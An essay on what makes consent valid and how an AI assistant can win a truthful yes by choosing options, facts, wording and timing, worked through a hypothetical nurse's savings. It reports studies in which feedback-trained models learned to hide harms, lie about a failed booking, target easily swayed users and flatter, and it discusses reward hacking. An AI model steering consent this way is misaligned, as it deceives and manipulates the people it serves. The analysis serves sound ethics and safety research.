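# Valid consent when an AI can shape the answer it gets

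## What makes consent valid

Consent is the act by which one person makes it permissible for another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon may remove a patient's appendix with the patient's agreement, but she commits battery if she makes the same cut in a competent adult who never agreed to it, even if the result is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a serious intrusion on an unwilling adult's body is impermissible even if it would help him and even if he agreed to it several times before changing his mind, unless other people are in grave danger.

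By agreeing to surgery, a patient releases the surgeon from her duty not to cut him, though the cut itself is the same with or without his agreement. Consent is in this sense a power to change other people's duties by communicating a decision. Many philosophers have adopted the legal theorist Heidi Hurd's description of it as moral "magic". The release covers only what the person agreed to. If a man lets a physician touch his testicles to check for cancer, the same touch for some other purpose would still wrong him.

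In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, the bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986) analyse consent as authorization, in which the patient uses whatever right or control he has to give someone else a right to act, and in doing so also takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. Wrongly concluding that someone consented therefore makes a wrong seem permitted and shifts some of the blame for it onto the victim.

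### The sign and the release

People give consent by some outward sign, such as a signature, a nod, or an arm held out to a nurse with a syringe, but they can give the sign without authorizing anything. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal but doesn't authorize it. They think patients often do the same with doctors.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free from control by others, intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. The second is consent that satisfies the rules of the local hospital, regulator or court. Either can occur without the other. In one of their cases, Carol, a nineteen-year-old, decides after long discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where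 nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery. She autonomously authorizes the transplant, but her consent is not legally valid. Conversely, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed it did not.

Institutions have a decent reason to write consent rules that mostly regulate the asker, the party who seeks permission. They can check what a doctor disclosed much more easily than what a patient understood. The rules therefore leave the state of mind of the consenter, who gives permission, to inference. As a result, people come to mistake the procedure for consent itself. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) reports a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's giving permission or agreeing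 to treatment. Most seem to have thought of informed consent as the doctor's explanation.

Lawyers often call consent "valid" when it satisfies the rules. Faden and Beauchamp find that label misleading and prefer "effective", because satisfying the rules leaves open whether the consent really released anyone. In the moral sense, consent is valid when it makes the act permissible. Faden and Beauchamp judge rules partly by how well they track autonomous authorization. All else equal, a good set of rules produces few false negatives, such as Carol's case, and few false positives, which are agreements that pass every formal test although the person did not act with substantial autonomy.

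### Information, voluntariness and competence

Consent is usually considered valid when the person giving it is informed, competent and acting voluntarily. All three conditions appear in the first principle of the Nuremberg Code, a set of ten principles for experiments on human beings. LSU Law's *The Nuremberg Code* records that the code came out of the trial of Karl Brandt and others for crimes against humanity. The first principle requires a research subject to have the legal capacity to consent, to be free to choose without "force, fraud, deceit, duress, over-reaching" or other constraint, and to know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision. The experimenter must tell the subject beforehand about the experiment's purpose, methods, duration, foreseeable hazards and possible effects on health.

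Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold. The information condition, for example, fails when a clear-headed patient, under no pressure, agrees to an operation after the surgeon has described its gravest risk only in Latin terms she cannot follow. The surgeon did not lie, and may only have wanted to impress her, but her consent does not cover a risk she did not understand. Disclosure matters mainly as a means to understanding, which is why Faden and Beauchamp hold that a physician who already knows all about a procedure can give informed consent to it without any explanation.

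Valid consent requires understanding only the material information, meaning the facts that matter to the decision, because nobody could understand everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists rival legal standards for identifying these facts: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values, however unusual. Under every standard, whoever is asking for consent normally still chooses the words and the order.

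*Voluntariness of Consent to Research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman, 2009) gives the clearest example of involuntary consent. A doctor tells his patient that he will stop treating her unless she enters his research project. If she enrols because of the threat, her consent is involuntary, even if she fully understands the project and is of sound mind.

Appelbaum and colleagues argue that an influence makes a decision involuntary only if it comes from outside the person, is intentional, is illegitimate, and actually causes the decision. Influence alone is not enough, since hardly any decision is free of it. On this account, if a doctor threatens a patient who already meant to enrol, the threat is reprehensible but her consent is still valid. (Whether a moral term like "illegitimate" belongs in a definition of voluntariness is much disputed.) Hard circumstances do not normally make a decision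 involuntary either. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors amputated the legs of people who would otherwise have died. Those patients had no decent alternative, but it would be perverse to conclude that they could not consent and that the doctors should not have operated.

Competence can be the only condition for valid consent that is missing. For instance, a person in an acute manic phase may hear all the facts about a treatment, from a doctor who applies no pressure, and be unable to weigh them. The same person may be competent a month later. Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a task, so a judgement that someone is incompetent needs to specify the task. A patient may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not about a complicated and dangerous one. Ability also comes in degrees, while permission mostly does not, so institutions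 must set a threshold and treat everyone above it alike. The right threshold may depend on the stakes.

These conditions matter much more for a yes than for a no. An uninformed yes does not give permission, but a refusal usually still binds even if it is uninformed. Suppose a competent patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. Under medical practice, the doctors still may not strap him down and operate.

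### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Voluntariness is the least settled of the conditions. Appelbaum and colleagues complained in 2009 that scholars had studied disclosure and competence at length but had barely explored what makes a choice voluntary. The most widely used scheme in bioethics, which Faden and Beauchamp developed with Nancy King, places influences on a spectrum from rational persuasion, which uses reasons and argument, to coercion, which uses an irresistible threat of harm. Manipulation is everything in between, whether it works by changing the options a person has or by changing how she perceives them without giving her reasons. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) sets out this scheme in order to criticise it.

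Bioethicists have generally held that persuasion is always permissible and that coercion almost never is. Many other kinds of influence fall between the two, including lying, slanting or withholding information, playing on fear or guilt, flattery, subliminal cues, resistible threats, and plain offers of a reward. Faden, Beauchamp and King judge whether such an influence invalidates consent by how easily the person could have resisted it and how far it interfered with her understanding.

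Blumenthal-Barby finds the category of manipulation too broad to be useful, because it would include a professor offering students extra credit for attending a lecture. Her more serious objection is that resistibility is the wrong measure for influence that people do not notice. When someone conceals an option or arranges a cue that works below awareness, the victim does not know there is anything to resist. Blumenthal-Barby thinks requiring substantial understanding does not solve this problem well either, since it would disqualify every decision based on inadequate information. She concludes that calling an influence "manipulation" does not settle whether the consent was valid, which has to be judged case by case.

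The gap has practical consequences even when the asker is human. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) observe that discussion of improper influence on research subjects had concentrated on coercion and on undue inducement, meaning offers so attractive that they cloud judgement. Dr. Khan, the recruiter in their example, uses neither, and if his strategy is objectionable, it is because it is manipulative. Beauchamp and Faden's later summary covers the general worry by counting an agreement as informed consent only if it is free of control by influences that "engineer the outcome". The phrase is apt, but it leaves open how to tell engineering an outcome from arguing for it well.

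### Why the question arises for AI

A rule such as "do not harm people or take what is theirs without their consent" is attractive for artificial agents because an agent could follow it while knowing very little about the people it serves. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. A machine that tried to do what was best for her would need to weigh her faith against her health, and it might get this badly wrong. Under a consent rule, it only has to ask her and leave her alone if she refuses. The rule would also stop a system from treating her against her will even if it could predict very reliably that patients like her are later glad to have received a treatment they refused.

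*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) proposes that, ideally, anyone whom an agent's action might adversely affect should consent to it. For example, a software assistant would need the friends' agreement before posting a photograph of its user with her friends. Singh wrote that AI researchers had not yet studied consent, and that programs applied it without any means of reasoning about it. He also criticized computing's existing "notice and choice" model, in which a company states what it will do with people's data and asks them to click to agree. He argued that people accept whatever terms they see because the terms are complicated and non-negotiable.

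Singh's own criteria are stricter. The consenter must be free of coercion, mentally fit, attentive and correctly informed, and the asker must neither mislead nor subjugate her. These criteria spell out the classical conditions in more detail, but they leave the same gap in the middle.

The consent rule protects people only if the consent is valid, and adopting the rule gives the agent a new reason to seek consent. For example, an assistant might manage a household's insurance for a company that earns a commission on every policy switch, but need the owner's permission to make one. The assistant decides which policies to list, which true facts to put first and when to raise the matter, and it may be able to estimate how this owner would answer each version of the request. It can seek a yes without lying, making threats or approaching anyone who is incompetent to consent. In Faden and Beauchamp's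 terms, it is searching among the agreements that pass the formal tests, and nothing in that search favours the ones the owner would give autonomously. It may therefore find agreements that pass the tests but are not autonomous.

Human salespeople do some of this too, and how much further an AI can take it is an empirical question. The Nuremberg Code offers a precedent for who is responsible. It gives everyone who initiates, directs or engages in an experiment a personal duty to determine the quality of the consent, which they may not delegate with impunity. By analogy, a company could not discharge that duty by having an AI ask for consent.

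It is still unclear what would count as good-quality consent when the asker has this much influence over the answer. Permission based on consent may be valid only if there is a substantive account of which influence is legitimate. If so, designers using a consent rule would no longer need to know what is good for each person, but they would still face a hard moral question: which ways of influencing a person are fair. People disagree about that as well.

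There are five main views of what makes consent valid. On the value-neutral view, a competent person's consent is valid if it was obtained without lies, threats or other prohibited influences, all of which can be identified without moral judgement. Moralized accounts make validity depend partly on what the asker had a right to do. A third view is that an influence doesn't invalidate consent if the consenter would endorse it once she knew how it had worked on her. Defenders of fair procedure hope to avoid needing a theory of influence by relying on safeguards on how consent is requested, such as a waiting period or an independent witness. The most cautious view is that doubts about consent obtained by an AI will persist whatever the safeguards, so such consent should permit less than consent ordinarily does.

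## How an AI can obtain a yes without lying or threatening

Mira is a nurse with £26,000 in an ordinary savings account. An AI assistant pays her bills and monitors her money, and the company behind it earns a fee whenever a customer joins a certain investment fund. The fund is lawful and suits some people. Funds like it beat a savings account in 80 out of 100 past five-year periods, but customers cannot withdraw their money for five years after joining. The assistant asks to move £20,000 of Mira's savings into the fund. It needs her permission, and the company has forbidden it to lie to her or threaten her.

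A presentation of the request is one full set of the assistant's decisions about options, facts, wording and timing. A great many presentations are truthful, and Mira's answer may depend on which one the assistant uses.

### Options, facts, wording and timing

The assistant could ask Mira which of three locked funds she prefers and describe all three fairly, without mentioning that she could leave her money where it is. Medical News Today reports a similar medical example from Blumenthal-Barby and her colleagues, in which a decision aid covers four methods of bowel screening but omits the option of having none. Such an aid can compare the methods fairly and still be biased toward having screening. In Mira's case, the omission mainly affects voluntariness, because she can hardly resist a narrowing of her options that she hasn't noticed. It also deprives her of information, since whether a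 fund is a good deal depends partly on what her present account pays.

The assistant can also influence Mira's answer by choosing which facts to present. It can mention the five-year lock once, plainly, and follow it with four accurate paragraphs on inflation. Because it pays her bills, it also has a record that her boiler is nineteen years old and that an engineer has come out twice since Christmas, but no rule about the fund would make it disclose this. Mira knows about the boiler too, but she may not think of it while she is reading about inflation. The boiler is plainly material to locking up most of her savings if material information means whatever she would find pertinent, but not if it means whatever sellers customarily mention.

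Wording can also leave someone misinformed without a false sentence. Readers may understand "better in 80 periods out of 100" differently from "worse in 20 out of 100", though the two look equivalent. In *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, Yeo draws on experiments by Mandel, who gave people a scenario in which a disease threatens 600 lives. Mandel asked how they understood phrases such as "400 die" when the text gave no figure for survivors, and 64% read the number as "at least 400", while 30% read it as exactly 400. When he added the word "exactly" in another experiment, the usual effect of wording on choice disappeared. Yeo concedes that some researchers failed to replicate the finding that the effect depends on this reading, but thinks a reasonable suspicion is enough to require doctors to add "exactly".

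An AI can undermine competence most easily by choosing when to ask. The assistant knows Mira's shifts, so it can send the request at eight in the morning after her third night on the ward, or in the week her father dies. The message would be the same, but she might be unable to weigh it. *Consent's Been Framed* (Chwang, 2015) gives an extreme case in which a man exploits a drunk woman's agreeable mood to have sex with her. He has neither coerced nor deceived her, and her consent is clearly invalid. Fatigue and grief usually impair judgment less than that, and most tired people are competent to decide most things. But because competence has a threshold, the assistant can choose an hour when Mira is only just above it.

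Assistants do talk with people at vulnerable moments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several life crises at once, in about one in 300. The study did not examine requests for consent, so the figure shows only that assistants have the opportunity to make them at such moments. Timing can also help people. Chwang cites the bioethicist Shlomo Cohen's point that a deadline often gets patients to think about a decision they would otherwise put off.

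### Ten truthful presentations

A yes is stable if the person would give it under every truthful presentation of the request, and presentation-dependent if they would give it under some truthful presentations but refuse under others. A hypothetical population shows how much an asker can gain by choosing the presentation.

Suppose there are ten truthful presentations. Of people like Mira, 10% would accept under all ten and 40% would refuse under all ten. The remaining 50%, the movable half, would accept each presentation with probability 0.4, independently of how they would answer the others. An assistant that picks a presentation at random gets a yes from 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 30% of people, and a third of those yeses are stable. (About one person in 19,000 would accept all ten by luck. The figures leave them out.)

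Now suppose the assistant predicts every answer perfectly and sends each person a presentation she will accept, if there is one. Someone in the movable half refuses all ten presentations with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the assistant gets a yes from 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.994 = 59.7% of people. The people who would say yes to any presentation now account for only 16.8% of the yeses, and the rest depend on the presentation. An auditor reading the exchanges one at a time would find a truthful message and an unforced answer in each.

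Real forecasts would be less accurate than this, but even poor ones help the assistant get a yes. Suppose it predicts a person's answer to each presentation separately, is right 70% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no, and sends a presentation it expects her to accept.

| How the assistant picks a presentation | People who say yes | Stable share of the yeses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.0% | 33.3% |
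| With forecasts that are right 70% of the time | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| With forecasts that are right 90% of the time | 52.7% | 19.0% |
| With perfect forecasts | 59.7% | 16.8% |

The assumption of independence matters more. Someone who dislikes one upbeat message probably dislikes the next. If each person in the movable half gives the same answer to all ten presentations, the assistant gains nothing by choosing among them, because 30% of people say yes however it asks, and every yes is stable. If people respond as if the ten presentations were only three different ones, an assistant with perfect forecasts gets a yes from 49.2% of them, and 26.8% of those yeses are stable.

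Correlation between people's responses, however, helps the company. If everyone in the movable half likes the same four presentations, the assistant can reach 60% by finding one of the four, without predicting any individual's response. It could find one by sending different versions to random customers and keeping the most successful.

These percentages are made up, and experiments would have to show how far AI systems move real choices, but the numbers are not far-fetched. Yeo reports that in a study of a hypothetical choice between cancer treatments, describing the outcomes as deaths instead of survivals raised acceptance of one treatment from 18% to 47%. That was a single change of wording, the same for everybody. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), an assistant that knows its user could do more, because a model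 of her values and weaknesses would reveal which arguments and framings are most likely to overcome her resistance.

The falling share of stable yeses matters more if a yes that depends on presentation is not valid consent. Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, argues that if someone would accept under one description and refuse under an equally informative one, her consent is irrelevant to whether others may proceed. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, replies that a tendency to reverse one's choice does not by itself invalidate consent. Director, in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, agrees with Gelinas and describes a furniture salesman who truthfully tells a customer that 90% of his couches last over five years, because he knows this will sell better than saying that 10% don't. The sale seems valid, as do many others like it.

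Chwang would accept the couch sale too (his own example is a bicycle). But he thinks that if consent to surgery has to be informed, it also has to be free of framing effects, because the stakes are high and the surgeon knows far more than the patient. Mira's decision is closer to surgery in both respects. On Hanna's view, about five in six of the yeses the perfect forecaster collects would not release the company from anything. On Director's view, all the yeses could be valid, at least where the presentations differ only in wording.

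### Why no presentation is neutral

Chwang examines the candidates for a neutral presentation in medicine and finds that none qualifies, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to order the company to use one. A patient who hears both figures, 90% survival and 10% mortality, may give more weight to whichever comes first. A pie chart avoids the loaded words, but a patient whose eye goes to red may decide differently when red marks the deaths than when it marks the survivors. Chwang also sees no reason to think that one format gets closer to what people authentically want, since some identify with their caution about losses and others with their appetite for gains.

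Yeo is less pessimistic and cites evidence against such order effects. Yeo proposes treating a presentation as acceptable until someone shows that it reliably misleads. By that test, "exactly 80 out of 100" is better than "80 out of 100". This seems a sensible way to remove the worst presentations, but it leaves many others, and Mira's answer may vary among those too. The AI still has to make its request at some hour and begin with some sentence. Behavioural scientists call the setting in which people choose "choice architecture", and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes it as omnipresent and influential.

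The assistant cannot solve this problem by inferring from Mira's behaviour what she would want if presentation had no effect on her. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour without normative assumptions. If Mira accepts one version on Monday and refuses another on Thursday, the assistant needs some view about which answer was the mistake.

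Director argues that because no frame is neutral, a doctor does nothing wrong merely by framing a choice, and that she should frame it towards what the patient wants. Director considers a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Jones is on a train so crowded that he is bound to bump into somebody, and he deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the closing doors. Director answers that the case shows only that we should not nudge people into harm.

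That may be right, but the argument assumes the doctor is trying to do what is good for her patient. An assistant whose operator earns a fee could easily be more like Jones. To tell whether it is more like the doctor or Jones, somebody has to judge what is good for Mira. A consent rule was attractive because designers would not have to make that judgment.

### Influence that nobody intended

The company need not have planned any of this. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, observes that wherever effective influence earns a reward, there is a strong incentive to move from rational persuasion to manipulation. Training can create that incentive without anyone noticing. Developers commonly score a language model's replies by how much people approve of them, then adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*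 (2023) points out that, without further constraints, this gives the model an incentive to win approval by any means. A phrase that plays down a drawback scores as well as a clear one if people approve of both equally.

The people giving approval may be ordinary users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method called RLUF. Its developers trained a model to predict positive reactions in live traffic and used those predictions as the reward. They reported a gain with real users, but also pressure towards "reward hacking", in which an AI earns high scores in ways its developers did not want.

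Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can produce. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead tended to rate the rest of the conversation highly. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences. In another setting, a booking had failed without the user's knowledge. The model often learned to lie about the failure, but it also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

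Nobody had told the model to do these things. In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users easy to sway. The model learned to recognise those users from cues about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers admit that the smoking set-up is unrealistic, but the 2% result suggests that a small minority of such users might be enough for a model to learn this behaviour.

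A model can single people out only if it can tell them apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can't. They trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they gave it 1,000 Reddit posts by people describing a quarrel, half of whom the Reddit community had judged to be at fault. For every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model absolved at-fault posters 3–4 percentage points more often. It still distinguished them from blameless posters as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often. Asking for honesty hardly helped, since the rise was 11 points for people who asked and 13 for those who made no request. When users stated their goals during training, the model mostly learned to indulge the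 ones who wanted validation.

These two patterns correspond loosely to the two ways of reaching 60% in Mira's case, a single presentation that works on nearly all movable people and a separate forecast for each person. Neither experiment involved requests for permission, and both used simulated users, so they do not show how much influence Mira's assistant would learn. But they make it plausible that a company could reward its assistant for completed transfers, test it for lies and threats, and still end up with a system that has learned which facts to leave out. In ratings from real users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average, though people who rate conversations may not be typical.

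### Power without ill will

The problem would remain even if the AI had better motives. In a short post, *Consent across power differentials* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar asks how to respect the wishes of someone you have a lot of control over. He writes that a party with enough power can manipulate any indicator of whether it is respecting those wishes, "even inadvertently".

Kumar gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in each situation the babysitter might create, including how the child will respond to small differences in the babysitter's manner. The babysitter may be fond of the child and want only to do what the child would like. But offering the child a choice creates one of those situations, and the babysitter already knows how each will turn out. Kumar asks whether the babysitter has any way to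 let the child meaningfully choose.

Kumar counts intelligence, speed and private knowledge as forms of power, alongside brute force and the support of others. An assistant that could forecast all ten of Mira's answers would be in the babysitter's position, and it would still have the forecasts even if its intentions were good. More measurement may not help either. If the company surveyed customers a month later about whether they had felt free to refuse, and rewarded the assistant for good results, training would favour presentations that produce both a yes and a contented answer to the survey. One reader of Kumar's post compared this to the trouble powerful people have in avoiding sycophants, who take care to hide their flattery from anyone who sincerely doesn't want it. A check outside the assistant's control, such as independent advice, might work better.

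Another reader accepted that a much cleverer guardian would often steer a person without her consent, even if the guardian were devoted to her welfare, and thought this could be right where the dangers are too complex for her to judge. In the same discussion, Kumar said he was very wary of deciding that less capable people need such care, because of the risk of paternalism. His tentative suggestions include reducing the power difference as far as possible, making decisions jointly and keeping up a dialogue.

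He also thinks consent involves more than informing people once and getting their agreement before acting. He argues that respecting their wishes includes leaving them room to seek recourse, change their minds, and realise things they could not have anticipated when they agreed. If Mira says yes to the fund and the boiler fails in March, she cannot get her money back for nearly five years.

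## The view that value-neutral rules are enough

On the value-neutral view, Mira's yes to the fund is valid if she was competent and the assistant followed a few rules when it asked her. It must not say anything false, leave out a material fact or threaten her, and its influence must stay below a set degree of control. In principle, an inspector could check whether it followed these rules without deciding whether the fund is good for her or whether the company deserves its fee. If her consent is valid, the company may move her money, and her boiler failing in March is bad luck that doesn't change this.

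In *The concept of voluntary consent* (2011), Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues propose that an action is voluntary if and only if the person does it intentionally and is substantially free from controlling influences. They reject the requirement that the action also be authentic, so a lifelong saver's one reckless gamble may still be voluntary. In their view, whether constraining circumstances undermine voluntariness depends on the situation and on the person's psychological capacities. They argue that their account, unlike others in bioethics, is not value-laden.

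### What the list has in its favour

An auditor with a transcript and the fund's documents could check most of the list in an afternoon, including whether the figure of 80 periods out of 100 was right and whether the five-year lock appeared in the transcript. A developer could test a system against the same rules before releasing it. It would be much harder to check whether Mira's yes expressed what she really wanted.

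People who disagree about morality could also accept the list. Mira's brother may think investment funds are parasitic and her colleague may think everyone should own one, but they can agree on whether the assistant told her about the lock. The list also protects Mira from people who think they know her interests better than she does. A creature might hate every moment of its life, be unable to admit this to itself, and sincerely say that it wants to go on living. Someone who cared about its autonomy might talk with it about what it wants, but would not kill it or set out to convince it that it wants to die.

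For AI, the main attraction of value-neutral rules may still be how little information the system needs. Some alignment researchers hope to build systems that work out what humans value and then pursue it, an approach known as ambitious value learning. Others have considered consent as an alternative, imagining a household robot that does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants it to act and understands the consequences. The owner first has to read the instruction booklet, and even then the robot asks no clarifying questions until she agrees to discuss her commands. It doesn't pry into her private life, even if that would be the best way to learn how to help her.

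A system that learned human values slightly wrong might do terrible things in pursuit of them. One with a fairly good grasp of informed consent would probably behave acceptably, though it would miss many chances to help. Its owner also wouldn't need to understand every effect of its actions. She can consent to her robot going out to buy bananas without knowing how its footsteps will alter next year's weather. But if the robot chose its steps to cause a hurricane and wreck the economy, it would need separate consent for that.

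The robot still faces part of the problem of values. It has to infer what its owner believes, to tell whether she is informed, and what she wants, to tell whether she consents. It cannot ask about everything, because nobody wants to approve every movement of its arm or be asked each morning about cream in the coffee. But for something as important as Mira's savings, it can insist on an explicit yes.

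Defenders of the list can accept that an act may pass it and still be wrong. In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Director imagines an evil doctor who uses a favourable wording to steer a patient against her interests. Director thinks the patient's consent is still valid, but the doctor acts wrongly because he has a duty to benefit her. The company might likewise wrong Mira by exploiting its position as her financial helper, even if she validly consented to the transfer. Separating valid consent from right action makes the value-neutral view easier to believe. However, it also means that a machine whose only rule was to get valid consent would be allowed to steer people against their interests, as the doctor does.

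Some items on the list are more controversial than they look. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers tested ordinary people's intuitions in more than two dozen scenarios and found that most thought a person deceived by fraud could still consent. Some philosophers also argue that no one can identify a threat without first settling what the asker was entitled to do. Still, a society could adopt "no falsehoods" as a rule for AI without agreeing on what "consent" means. Requests that break none of the rules are a more serious problem.

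### Framing passes the test

In the best-known medical experiment on framing, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982), the researchers asked 1,153 people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. The participants were 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. The researchers varied whether the treatments were named, whether outcomes were described as chances of living or of dying, and whether the data were cumulative probabilities or life expectancies.

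In all three populations, surgery was substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living. It was also more attractive when it was named and when the figures gave life expectancy. (The shift from 18% to 47% mentioned earlier comes from a later paper by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky, also about surgery and radiation.) The choices were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show how many real patients would have changed their minds. But the physicians were susceptible too, which suggests that teaching patients more medicine would not solve the problem.

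A surgeon could use either wording without lying or making a threat. A rule against the distorting wording would be difficult to write, because it is hard to know in advance which one distorts. In the classic experiments, talk of gains makes people prefer the safer option. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) points out that the effect is reversed in choices between treatments, where people are more willing to take the risky treatment when they read about lives saved. Choices about preventive behaviour follow the classic pattern. A regulator would have to find out which way the effect runs for each kind of decision, and Mira's assistant could find out sooner by trying both wordings on customers.

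A better defense of the value-neutral view is that some of these effects are failures of information. Mandel found that many people read such numbers as minimums, so Yeo holds that a doctor who says only "10 die" has violated a duty of proper disclosure, even though the sentence is true. The reading varies with context. When Mandel told 97 people a story in which medical resources were scarce, most read the number of survivors as a maximum. Experimenters can measure such misreadings, so a rule against causing them would fit on the list.

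Numbers also frighten or reassure people, and the neutral answer doesn't cover that effect. Yeo describes a dispute between two bioethicists, Simkulet and Cohen. Simkulet thinks that every treatment warrants a certain amount of fear and hope, and that patients don't properly understand a treatment if its wording reliably produces the wrong amount. Cohen replies that this makes understanding depend partly on a judgement about whether the treatment is worth choosing. Cohen seems right about that. But if the information rule covers only the figures, it leaves the asker free to decide how frightened the patient will be when she reads them.

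The rule about control might fill this gap. Suppose an inspector measured control by how much the assistant's choice of presentation raised the chance of a yes. Among the movable half of customers in the earlier example, an assistant with perfect forecasts raises it from 40% to 99.4%, which looks like a lot of control. But if Mira's hospital offered to add £5,000 to her investment, telling her so might raise the chance just as much, and nobody would object. To exempt statements like this, the inspector would have to decide which true statements gave Mira a reason to join the fund and which only made her more likely to join.

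### Whether a framed yes gives permission

Hanna argues that consent is irrelevant when it depends on how the choice is described. He starts from the idea that people waive their rights under particular descriptions. A patient should be willing to accept surgery under any morally relevant description of it, and Hanna thinks "90% survive" and "10% die" are both morally relevant. A patient who accepts the first and would refuse the second has therefore, paradoxically, both waived her right and kept it. Her doctor might answer that she was given the first description and said yes, but Hanna finds it hard to believe that permission could depend on something "as trivial as how the question is asked". He also thinks it doesn't help to appeal to what she would have chosen under ideal conditions. He suggests, more tentatively, that consent may have no moral force of its own.

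Director objects that people consent for trivial reasons all the time. Someone may sleep with a new partner partly because of an enticing cologne. A customer may order the salad special because the waiter mentioned it and not the steak, and it would be absurd for the waiter to refuse to bring the salad. If every arbitrary influence invalidated consent, very little consent would be valid.

Director then offers a more plausible version of Hanna's principle, in which consent is invalid only when it depends on something that *ought not* to be relevant to the decision. Director rejects this version as a kind of paternalism, because competent adults have a right to be inconsistent and irrational without others interfering. The disagreement is therefore normative. Anyone who holds that framing sometimes invalidates consent has to say what should influence a decision, and the list of rules is then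 no longer neutral. Under a neutral list, every truthful presentation is fair, including the one the assistant selected because Mira was tired and would like it.

Director's position is coherent, but the examples make it look easier to defend than it is. The waiter did not search for a description of the specials that this customer would be unable to refuse. Treating Mira's yes as invalid because of framing also need not be paternalistic. It would leave her money where it is, whereas Director is worried about people who treat a patient's irrationality as a licence to operate on her.

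### Chwang's repair

Chwang tries to accept the worry about framing while keeping the moral force of consent. He compares framing to ignorance. A doctor whose patient is ignorant informs the patient and then asks for consent, rather than concluding that consent is worthless. Chwang argues that a doctor should likewise remove the framing effect and then ask. The patient's consent is free of the effect if no alternative frame would have turned the yes into a no.

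Chwang wants to change the actual patient so that her answer no longer depends on the frame. If doctors had a hat that made its wearer perfectly consistent, for example, they could ask her to put it on. He rejects a condition that is easy to confuse with this one, that the patient *would* consent if she were immune to framing. That would be hypothetical consent from an idealised patient, and doctors normally need real consent from the real one.

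Without the hat, Chwang suggests telling patients about framing itself: that 90% survival is the same as 10% mortality, and that people often respond differently to the two. He cites one study in which advising people to "think like a scientist" reduced the effect, and another in which the effect disappeared after people wrote down the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. Director is extremely doubtful, and quotes Blumenthal-Barby's view that there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them. Chwang accepts that the best method is an empirical question. He also considers that two methods might each make a patient consistent but in opposite directions. For example, thinking like a scientist might lead her to accept a treatment, while thinking like an insurance agent might lead her to refuse it. He would warn her about that as well.

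The repair is promising for a surgeon who has two wordings and wants to know what her patient thinks, but Mira's assistant chooses among ten presentations to get a yes. Suppose a regulator required the company to get a yes from each customer under several presentations before acting. The table uses the same invented population as before to compare the results when the presentations are drawn at random and when an assistant with perfect forecasts picks them.

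| Presentations the customer must accept | Random draw: people who say yes | Random draw: stable share of the yeses | Assistant picks: people who say yes | Assistant picks: stable share of the yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 55.6% | 57.7% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 13.2% | 75.8% | 51.6% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 95.1% | 28.3% | 35.3% |

Requiring a person to accept several randomly drawn presentations soon screens out most of the yeses that depend on presentation. When the assistant picks the presentations, requiring three acceptances screens out almost none of these yeses, because most people whose answer depends on presentation would accept at least three of the ten, and the assistant knows which ones. Even five acceptances of presentations the assistant picked are only slightly better evidence of a stable yes than one acceptance of a random presentation.

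The figures depend on people judging each presentation afresh. Someone who has just said yes may want to be consistent, and then the order also matters. There are 720 ways to choose three of ten presentations and order them, so a rule meant to reduce the influence of presentation would give the assistant 720 sequences to choose from instead of ten single presentations.

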